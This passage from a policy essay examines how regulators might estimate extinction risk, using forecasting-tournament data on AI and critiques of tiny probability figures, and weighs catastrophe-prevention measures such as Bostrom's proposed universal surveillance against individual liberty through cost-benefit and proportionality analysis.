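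The principle is attractive, but it doesn't clearly favour leaving developers alone. People who reasonably believe that an activity might kill them can also object to being exposed to that risk without their consent. US workplace law requires an agency to show that a toxic substance poses a significant risk before it acts. A similar requirement for extinction risk would give Narayanan and Kapoor much of what they want, but it would again depend on how well anyone can estimate the risk.

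Distraction is the weakest objection to a survival goal itself, because every new goal competes for money and staff, and a legislature can limit the damage by giving this one a separate budget and keeping existing protections. The risk of industry capture is mainly a reason to be careful with licences and bans on open models.

These critics disagree about restrictions, so a legislator could not follow all of them. Cremer and Kemp argue that scholars of existential risk dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think attempts to restrict powerful AI would mostly fail and would cause harm.

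## Whether the probability of extinction can be estimated

Regulators need some estimate of how likely extinction is to apply cost-benefit analysis or a probability ceiling. They need less to apply a feasibility standard, because once they find the risk significant, they only have to determine what firms can do about it. They can apply a compute threshold without any probability estimate, although the legislators who chose the threshold presumably had some idea of the danger. Anyone who thinks the estimates are worthless therefore has a strong reason to reject the first two methods.

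Some scholars think catastrophic risks involve deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody can give a well-grounded probability. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose 1937 examples included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years later. Keynes thought people had no basis for any probability in such cases, not even one they held with low confidence. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King take the same view of pandemics, nuclear annihilation and subjection to robots, and think people can discuss them only by telling stories.

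### How much depends on the number

In earlier sections, everybody accepted that the hypothetical activity had a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1 million. Suppose instead that respectable estimates range from 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10,000, and that the $20 billion safeguard still removes 90% of the risk. At $10 million for each person alive, the safeguard's yearly benefit ranges from $72 million to $7.2 trillion.

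| Yearly risk before the safeguard | Yearly benefit of the safeguard | Cost-benefit test | Ceiling of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $72 million | Fails | Activity complies without the safeguard |
| 1 in 100 million | $720 million | Fails | Activity just complies without the safeguard |
| 1 in 10 million | $7.2 billion | Fails | Activity just complies with the safeguard |
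| 1 in 1 million | $72 billion | Passes | Activity must stop |
| 1 in 100,000 | $720 billion | Passes | Activity must stop |
| 1 in 10,000 | $7.2 trillion | Passes | Activity must stop |

The safeguard breaks even at a starting risk of about 1 in 3.6 million. A feasibility standard would require the safeguard in every row if the activity was indispensable and officials had found the risk significant.

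If an official thought the six figures equally likely, the average benefit would be about $1.3 trillion, and nine-tenths of that would come from the highest figure, in the bottom row. Even a 1 in 360 chance that this figure was right would be enough to justify the safeguard, so the official mostly needs to know whether it deserves any credence.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was an unusually careful attempt to find out what well-informed people think the risks are. Hadshar, writing with the organisers, reports that 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, took part. They forecast the risks from nuclear weapons, biology and AI, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. Because nobody could be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted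 it, the organisers experimented with rewarding people for predicting what other participants would say.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

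Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion had not materially changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will ever embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This evidence does not cover the sceptics.

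The format may also have contributed. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants complained about long comment threads and mostly anonymous teammates. One reader noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Another, quoting the full report, wrote that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk. The expert median may therefore be a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

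A survey of the public raised a more basic doubt, because estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when people gave them as odds, such as 1 in 1 million, instead of as percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters, who were more used to such numbers. That is plausible, though an effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of about a thousand.

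By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that individually neither did better than simply predicting no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But forecasters' accuracy on these short-run questions did not correlate significantly with how high they thought the long-term risks were, so the results do not show which group to believe about extinction.

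Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts put it at 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for experts. If the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk depended on expecting slow progress, they now have a reason to raise them. But a forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that AI will not cause human extinction.

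The gap between the two groups matters less for a probability ceiling than it seems, because both estimates far exceed Russell's limit. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or roughly 5,000 times the limit. The AI experts' 3 percent is about 1 in 2,600 a year, or roughly 40,000 times the limit. AI could meet the limit only if both estimates were thousands of times too high. An error that large is possible, since changing the format of the question shifted the public survey's estimate by an even larger factor.

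### When the calculation may be wrong

Very small estimates have a different weakness, even when calculated carefully. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what someone should believe after reading a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 1 billion. That figure applies only if the report's argument is sound, and the chance that the argument contains a serious mistake is probably much greater than 1 in 1 billion.

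If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability the reader wants is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1 in 1 million. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is about 1 in 1 billion. The total is just over 1 in 1 million, about a thousand times the report's figure of 1 in 1 billion.

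According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Even if the report gave a figure that small, the total would still be 1 in 1 million under the same two assumptions.

Ord and colleagues give some evidence that the chance of a flaw is often higher than 1 in 1,000. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, although they know that a mistake could kill. Even when scientists calculate correctly, their model may leave out something important or their theory may be mistaken.

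One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the probability as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general. But when a report's estimate is close to zero, almost any other figure is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower an estimate close to 100 percent.

An estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is harder to defend. A flaw in the safety case for a collider would not give physicists any particular reason to expect a disaster. Putting that chance at 1 in 1 billion instead of 1 in 1,000 would give a total risk almost identical to the report's. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the chance is very difficult to estimate. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a tiny calculated risk, but it does not provide a reliable estimate to replace it.

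The possibility of error also makes strict ceilings very hard to meet. If a firm relies on one argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, it can meet a limit of 1 in 100 million only if the risk would be below about 1 in 100,000 even without that argument. Independent arguments help, because all of them would have to fail together. If two arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if both failed, error would add only 1 in 1 billion to the risk. At the same odds, meeting Kent's limit of 10^−15 would take four arguments that shared no assumptions, which few fields could provide.

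Allowing for error hardly changes the estimates for AI because they are so much higher. Ord and colleagues note that it might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent. A more serious problem is that the 10 percent may have been only a guess.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability of extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but AI has no comparable record. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

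A good theory can sometimes make up for missing data. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often larger ones occur. Scientists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and political decisions, and nobody has a similar theory for these.

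The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and people usually trust a forecaster's judgement because of past success. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why relying on past success fails for rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates a 1 in 1 million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Showing reliably that the first forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

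Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Some scoring methods impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that other biases might push estimates down, but set these aside because they think people who want to restrict freedom should have to justify their numbers.

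Even a 1 percent chance of extinction, multiplied by billions of deaths, could seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Governments owe an explanation to the people those measures would burden, and a forecaster's estimate alone is a poor explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor would still let governments use forecasts of AI's economic effects or its performance on well-defined tasks, because governments can soon check those forecasts against what happened.

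*Big bang, low bar* replies to this kind of objection that governments often have to choose with poor information. The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper points out that when doing nothing is one of the options, officials must work with rough and contested probabilities because they have nothing better.

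Another reply is that the same uncertainty applies to claims about the effects of restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The criticism is fair, because their claim also concerns an unprecedented event. They could drop the claim and still argue that restrictions lack justification, but that argument would depend on who has the burden of proof, and Russell would place it on developers.

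Narayanan and Kapoor also say that anyone who does use the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because domain experts have done worse in past research. The 2025 results weaken that advice, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts were less wrong about AI.

Their argument is strong against any policy that depends on whether the risk is 3 percent or 0.38 percent, but weaker against precautions that would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities. Poor evidence for a high estimate does not show that the risk is low, and in the invented case even a small chance that the highest estimate was right would justify the safeguard.

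### Separating ignorance from chance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) tries to express AI risk mathematically without relying on a single probability. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. Her "belief" that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because she has seen one star. The "plausibility" of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. Asked for a probability, she might say 1/3, based on the sides she has seen. Lohn thinks the main difficulty in estimating AI risk is like not knowing what is on the die's sides.

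He proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1. C is their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is their certainty that it will not, and the rest is ignorance. Belief is then C, plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C / (C + N).

Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. Both groups could hold the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would reach 0.1 percent if N, the belief against a catastrophe, were 0.4995, and the concerned group would reach 25 percent if N were 0.0015. The sceptics would then be ignorant about half of what matters, and the concerned group about nearly all of it. The groups would agree that there was little evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much there was against one.

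Nobody asked the groups these questions, so the figures show only what is possible, including that an estimate like 25 percent can come from almost no evidence in either direction. Lohn suggests that officials also ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side, which is sensible and would take little effort.

The mathematics is less helpful when officials need to combine opinions. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and a second, independent expert is 20 percent certain. If the rest of each expert's belief is "don't know", their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32 percent. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives about 4 percent. Lohn admits that the available rules can produce strange results and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". An official given a belief of 0.05 percent and a plausibility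 above 99 percent would still have to decide whether to spend $20 billion.

### Deciding without a trusted number

The maximin rule needs no probabilities. Officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin's main fault is that it doesn't account for how unlikely the worst outcome is. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a new heart drug that will most likely save thousands of lives. There is a 0.001 percent chance that the trials have missed a serious long-term danger, which could harm millions of people. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug.

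Maximin does even worse in the invented case. Extinction is the worst possible outcome with or without the safeguard, so the rule gives officials no reason to install it, even though it would remove nine-tenths of the risk. Officials following the rule would ban the activity instead. If the activity were making vaccines against a pandemic that might kill everyone, extinction would also be possible under a ban, and maximin would give officials no basis for choosing between the options.

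Phillips-Robins adopts Sunstein's broader version of this objection, which is that precautions often carry catastrophic risks of their own. Virus research was one example. Missile defences are another, because they might make a nuclear war less deadly or help start one. A rule against taking any catastrophic risk would therefore forbid both building them and not building them.

More flexible rules are meant to avoid these problems. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* proposes guidance for US agencies that cannot quantify a likelihood with confidence. An agency would have to say so, summarise the credible scientific evidence and describe several possible scenarios. It would also have to consider catastrophic outcomes, even unlikely ones, as long as the analysis had scientific support and was "not based on pure conjecture". The wording comes largely from the rules for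 environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already know how to apply.

The proposed guidance also mentions some formal methods. Robust decision making means choosing an option that performs acceptably in many scenarios. A safe minimum standard protects some basic level of a resource unless the cost is intolerable. The α-maxmin method scores each option by its worst and best outcomes, with a weight of α on the worst and 1 − α on the best.

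In the invented case, α is effectively a probability, so an official who chose it would be making much the same judgement as one who estimated the risk, but would not have to look at any evidence. Without the safeguard, the worst outcome is a loss of $80 quadrillion and the best is a profit of $100 billion, while a ban produces neither. The method therefore favours a ban unless α is below about 1 in 800,000.

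Precaution without a trusted probability estimate is easiest to defend when scientists can describe a credible way for the harm to happen, when the precaution creates no comparable danger, and when people can reverse it later. Delaying a collider experiment by five years would meet these conditions fairly well, since physicists could still run it if the danger proved imaginary, whereas nobody could undo an extinction. A permanent ban on vaccine research would not meet them, because people could die for lack of a vaccine and lifting the ban would not reverse those deaths.

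### Whether officials can avoid probabilities

Phillips-Robins would object that "credible" already implies a probability. He regards deep uncertainty as incoherent in practical policymaking, because officials' actions reveal the probabilities they assign. People take the New York subway even if they say nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on it tomorrow, and they would not take it if they thought an attack was likely. An official who does nothing about a risk has likewise implicitly judged that acting would not be worthwhile.

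He supports this with the "Dutch book" argument, which holds that people whose bets break the laws of probability can lose money no matter what happens. For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry, loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Critics reply that a sensible person can refuse to bet on strange events. Phillips-Robins answers that officials cannot refuse, because they have to adopt some policy.

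In the invented case, an official's decision to refuse the safeguard depends on her values as well as her estimate of the starting risk. If she counts everyone alive at $10 million each, she acts as if the risk were below 1 in 3.6 million. If she counts only Americans at that value, she could refuse while believing that the risk was as high as 1 in 150,000. She might also refuse because she objects to monitoring people. Even someone who knew her values could learn from her decision only whether her estimate was above or below a threshold.

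The fact that officials act as if a probability were correct is also no evidence that it is. The law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that numbers extracted in this way may have no credible basis. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrates this with the question of whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. A political scientist could give a probability if pressed, but nobody would think of acting on it.

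Phillips-Robins replies that officials should respond to bad estimates by making better ones. This is good advice about floods, because each year's weather helps to correct the estimates, but it is much less helpful about extinction, where even a huge error might never be discovered, as Narayanan and Kapoor's two forecasters show. Sceptics about probability also face a problem, because Gersen and Vermeule conclude that, under deep uncertainty, choosing the option with the best possible outcome is just as rational as choosing the one with the least bad worst outcome. If they are right, uncertainty alone gives officials no reason to be cautious.

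Phillips-Robins is right that an official who refuses to give a number must still make the decision, and that critics can challenge a stated assumption more easily than a hidden one. But he does not show that the number deserves much trust, and he partly concedes this in his proposals. He would have US agencies begin with cost-benefit analysis, but also require a convincing explanation in words whenever the result depends on a very small chance of an enormous loss.

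He gives two reasons for requiring this. One is the fat-tailed uncertainty behind Weitzman's theorem. The other is "fanaticism", in which a large enough claimed loss outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. If officials accepted this reasoning, anyone could block a project by suggesting that it might end the world. Phillips-Robins suggests giving claims less credence the more extravagant they are, so that a bigger claimed benefit can even lower a policy's expected value. *Big bang, low bar* adds that the problem hardly arises for AI at present, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

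In the hypothetical case, an official following this advice could publish the break-even figure of 1 in 3.6 million, describe how the activity might kill everyone, and explain why she thought the risk was above or below that figure. Her critics could then dispute her explanation without having to estimate the probability themselves.

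## How much individual liberty the goal may cost

After estimating the risk, an official must still decide what people may have to give up to reduce it. The safeguard in the hypothetical case costs $20 billion a year, but that figure does not include the burden on everyone who would have to work under constant observation. A regulator who ignores this burden will tend to choose the most intrusive measure available, because closer monitoring nearly always reduces the risk a little more.

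Keating sees the same conflict in ordinary accident law. Driving a car or lighting a stove puts other people in some danger, so a law that forbade all danger would forbid nearly every action. But if the law allowed every danger, people would be too exposed to plan their lives. In 2003 he wrote, "Maximal security extinguishes liberty, and maximal liberty extinguishes security." Draper applies this passage to the survival of the species.

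People need a good deal of both security and freedom. *Pressing Precaution* borrows John Stuart Mill's point that someone who might lose everything in the next instant could value only the pleasure of the moment. Keating adds that people need freedom because they can judge for themselves which aims are worth pursuing.

### Risks to oneself and risks to others

Keating separates what is rational for one person from what is reasonable to impose on others. A climber may rationally risk her life on a mountain if the climb means enough to her, but she may not expose strangers to the same danger just because she judges that her enjoyment outweighs their risk. Draper similarly distinguishes a fully informed worker who takes a dangerous job for extra pay from an unwilling person exposed to the same danger, who becomes a means to somebody else's end.

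An activity that might cause extinction always imposes its risk on people who have not agreed to it, because nobody can consent on behalf of the whole species. This gives a regulator good grounds to restrict the firm that runs the activity, but much weaker grounds to restrict people who are not involved in it.

Keating holds that duties not to harm others are more demanding than duties to benefit them. The law forbids fraud, but a general duty to volunteer useful information would force people to work for others. By the same reasoning, a rule that stops a laboratory from endangering its neighbours enforces a duty not to harm. A rule that makes an office worker wear a camera, in case some stranger is building a weapon, requires her to contribute to other people's safety although she endangers nobody. Governments sometimes demand such contributions, as with taxes and jury service, but they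 need a stronger reason to demand her privacy.

Draper proposes that liberty should give way when a risk to life is significant, but thinks people must otherwise stay free to put each other in some limited danger. He warns that officials who simply weigh liberty against security are likely to favour security too much. He also notes that restricting liberty can create new risks, depending on who gains power.

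Draper says that only significant risks qualify for special treatment, a requirement that is supposed to protect people from restrictions aimed at trivial dangers. But he sets no minimum probability, so how well the requirement works for extinction depends on what officials count as significant. They could argue that even a 1 in 10 billion chance of extinction was significant because the harm would be so great, and that reducing it took priority over any conflicting liberty.

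Small restrictions can also add up. Draper observes that legislators pass a separate law for each newly discovered danger, and that these laws gradually reduce liberty. Officials who assess the combined risk of many activities should therefore also consider the total burden that the safeguards impose.

### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

Bostrom makes the most developed case for much heavier restrictions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He begins with the point that humanity was lucky that atomic bombs are hard to make. Each one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nobody knew bombs would be this hard to make when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion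 with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

The US government might have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. If the government had confiscated glass and batteries, people would have hidden some. Bostrom expects that hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, whether from hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

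Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. People can never put a ball back, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In his more exact version, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

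That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from secretly preparing serious crimes. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, 1.2 billion deaths would be enough, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology threatened extinction. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

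His argument for surveillance mainly concerns cheap weapons that individuals could use. Some of the other dangers he describes would need different remedies. If two nuclear powers would each gain a great advantage by striking first, watching their citizens would not remove the incentive to strike. If millions of polluters could together cause a catastrophic rise in temperature, the police could punish them after they polluted, because emissions take time to build up to a dangerous level.

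Bostrom finds most remedies too weak to protect against cheap weapons of mass destruction. Threats of punishment do not deter someone who is willing to die. Even halving the number of people who wanted to destroy civilisation might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because those who remained could well be enough to do it. Stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic and enormously costly. He concludes that states would need to monitor people closely enough to intercept anyone preparing an attack, and that some form of global governance would have to prevent any state from opting out. In his view, a country that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists.

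In Bostrom's illustration of such a system, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and human officers examine anything suspicious. He estimates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output.

At that price, monitoring 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, the system would justify its cost by cutting the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 71,000. Several of the existential-risk estimates discussed earlier are higher than that, so a convincing objection to the Panopticon must rest on something other than its price.

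One such objection is that the system would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could kill everyone, a system that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss about eight. To keep the chance of missing anyone to 1 percent, its failure rate could be no higher than about 1 in 800,000. Bostrom accepts that the system in his scenario would have to be extremely reliable. But a system that was merely very good would take away nearly as much liberty and, in this extreme case, provide almost no protection.

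Bostrom also considers a policy of imprisoning people who have done nothing yet if unreliable indicators put their chance of trying to destroy a city above 1 percent. At that threshold, as many as 99 of every 100 prisoners could be innocent. He expects the public to support the policy strongly after losing a few great cities. He may well be right, but support from a terrified population would not show that people would accept the policy before any city was lost.

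### Huemer's dilemma

The philosopher Michael Huemer, who until recently had seen no very strong argument against libertarianism, describes a similar problem in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). He argues that advancing technology lets people produce larger effects at lower cost, and that nearly anything capable of doing great good can also do great harm. If this trend continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply. Huemer thinks somebody among 8 billion people would do it almost at once.

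Huemer considers three responses and finds fault with each. Governments could restrict the most dangerous technologies, but there may be too many of them, and perhaps nobody can foresee which ones matter. Governments could also build defences, but attacking is usually cheaper than defending. He cites US defence secretary Robert McNamara's warning to the Soviet Union that if it built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. The third response is to keep everyone under constant watch, especially government officials. Huemer ends by asking his readers for a better alternative.

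Huemer's prediction extends a trend a long way. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 but are still far beyond an individual's reach, because the essential material is so hard to make. Missiles are also a poor guide to other threats. Cleaner indoor air and better protective equipment work against many diseases at once, including unforeseen ones, so defenders don't need a separate response to every new pathogen. But Huemer's argument requires only one technology with no such obstacle or defence.

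Huemer also counts future people. He estimates that about 100 trillion people would be born if humanity lasted another million years, so even a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. Shulman and Thornley's objection to ruinous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk applies here too.

One reader replying on Huemer's page argued that losing privacy need not mean tyranny, because hunter-gatherers had no secrets from each other. That comparison ignores the difference in power, since members of a small band can all watch one another, whereas a modern state can watch people who cannot watch it. Another reader, Matthew Skene, suggested making suppliers legally liable for what their customers do, so that suppliers would investigate buyers. This would shift scrutiny from the whole population to people who want dangerous goods. Liability alone would be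 too weak against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, but a licence could require the same checks in advance.

### How the remedy could cause a catastrophe

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance capable of stopping any crime might also protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. A world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

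If the law counts a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, officials have to include the risk of tyranny in the same calculation as the risk of extinction. The invented safeguard cuts the yearly chance of extinction by 9 in 10 million. A surveillance system that achieved the same cut but added a 10 in 10 million yearly chance of permanent tyranny would make an existential catastrophe slightly more likely overall. If the goal covered only extinction, officials could ignore the added risk of tyranny, so the law would need to protect liberty separately.

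An opinion piece from AIER, an American institute that favours free markets, calls the state the greatest existential threat of all, because governments have killed far more people than individuals or companies have. It also argues that nobody can regulate the regulators, but its main example is the unproven conjecture that US-funded research caused COVID-19. The historical record of killings is stronger evidence, but as Huemer points out, until now almost nobody except a government had the means to kill more than a few thousand people. The record therefore shows that powerful states are dangerous, but not whether they are more dangerous than individuals with much better weapons would be.

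Legal limits on surveillance may not last. Bostrom quotes the privacy analyst Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that officials can activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be difficult to remove and would still be there when less scrupulous people came to power.

Bostrom suggests that governments might build a reliable monitoring system in advance and leave most of its powers unused, mainly because they could not build one quickly enough after a threat appeared. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions, leaving governments only a few days before somebody tried. Building the system carefully in calm times might also prevent governments from building a more dangerous one in a panic.

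His best argument is about timing, but it supports some preparations much better than others. A government could draft emergency laws, find out who supplies dangerous materials and stockpile protective equipment without monitoring anyone. A dormant surveillance system is different because a future tyrant could switch it on. The hope that a well-designed system would prevent a worse one is also speculative, since a worse government might inherit it.

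### Finding mistakes in a free society

People who are free to criticise the authorities can find dangers that officials miss or prefer not to mention. Draper describes public-health officials who face a 10 percent chance of disaster but say nothing, because they could lose their jobs over a false alarm. Journalists and independent scientists do not have the same reason to keep quiet. Kent's objection to the Brookhaven safety review, for example, led its writers to withdraw a claim they could not defend.

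Secrecy makes such corrections harder. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that its scientists expected to yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Because the test was secret, outsiders had little chance to catch the mistake, though they might have missed it too.

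Openness can also spread instructions for causing harm. Suppose 1,000 scientists know how to make a terrible weapon, and each independently has a 1 in 200 chance of publishing the method. The chance that at least one publishes is more than 99 percent. A government can reasonably treat publishing a working recipe differently from criticising a safety review. If it restricts both, it may silence the people most likely to notice that its precautions are failing.

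### Controls on materials and facilities

Bostrom also describes measures that would restrict far fewer people. Governments could allow a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who work with dangerous organisms, and suppliers could verify who their customers are.

He warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time. They would not work if the ingredients were as common as glass and batteries. But for several of the dangers that worry people today, a would-be attacker or developer still needs something scarce, such as enriched uranium, synthetic DNA or a very large amount of computing power. While that remains true, a government can control much of the danger by watching a few facilities.

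### Whether survival always comes before liberty

People must be alive to have any liberty, as those who favour severe restrictions often argue, so nobody should accept certain extinction for a little more freedom. But it doesn't follow that every small reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs every liberty. People must also be alive to enjoy a holiday, yet they accept a small risk of death when they drive to the coast.

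The invented case shows how much the size of the reduction matters. Each year the safeguard operates, it lowers each person's chance of dying in an extinction by 9 in 10 million. That adds an average of about 19 minutes to the life of someone with 40 years left to live. If she had to wear a camera all year in return, she might well prefer to give up the 19 minutes.

The comparison changes if regulators monitor only the people who create the risk. Suppose 2 million people take part in the activity, and the other 8 billion or so are not monitored. If everyone alive gains an average of 19 minutes of life, the total is about 53 days for each person monitored. Monitoring everyone would gain only 19 minutes for each person monitored.

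These figures leave out what people would give up for their children or for the future of humanity, which could be much more than 19 minutes. They also give every liberty the same value, although having a camera in one's bedroom is far more intrusive than filling in a form to buy a virus sample. Keating's view that people should sacrifice safety only for something of comparable importance helps here, because it requires asking which liberty is at stake. The freedom to speak, meet in private or oppose the government is much more likely to meet that standard than the freedom to buy dangerous materials anonymously.

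### A proportionality test for safeguards

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may limit a right. The government must have a legitimate aim, and the measure must be suited to achieving it. The measure must also be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work equally well. Finally, the benefit must be large enough to justify the loss of liberty. A regulator could apply the same four steps to a safeguard against extinction.

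The original example assumed that the only safeguard was monitoring everyone who engages in the activity. Suppose instead that the activity requires a special material made by only 20 suppliers, whom the government could license and inspect. It could then monitor the 2 million participants as well, and finally monitor the whole population to catch people who work in secret.

| Safeguard, each added to the one above | Yearly chance of extinction that remains | Further expected deaths prevented each year | People watched for each of those deaths |
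|---|---|---|---|
| License and inspect 20 suppliers | 2 in 10 million | 6,400 | Very few |
| License and monitor 2 million participants | 1 in 10 million | 800 | 2,500 |
| Monitor all 8 billion people | 0.5 in 10 million | 400 | 20 million |

Preventing extinction is a legitimate aim, so all three safeguards pass the first step. But that aim covers only measures that serve it. The police would need a separate justification to search the recordings for tax evaders or protesters.

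To show that a safeguard is suitable, officials need evidence that it would reduce the risk. Licensing suppliers would achieve little if people could easily make a substitute at home, as would monitoring if dangerous work looked the same as harmless work. Monitoring everyone would also produce many false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people each year, officers would have to investigate 8 million innocent people.

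The necessity step would rule out monitoring the participants if licensing the suppliers worked just as well. In the table, licensing works slightly less well, so monitoring could pass. Officials should still have to look for less intrusive ways to achieve the same result. For example, a sensor on a machine could record when somebody used it, without recording everything that person said and did all day.

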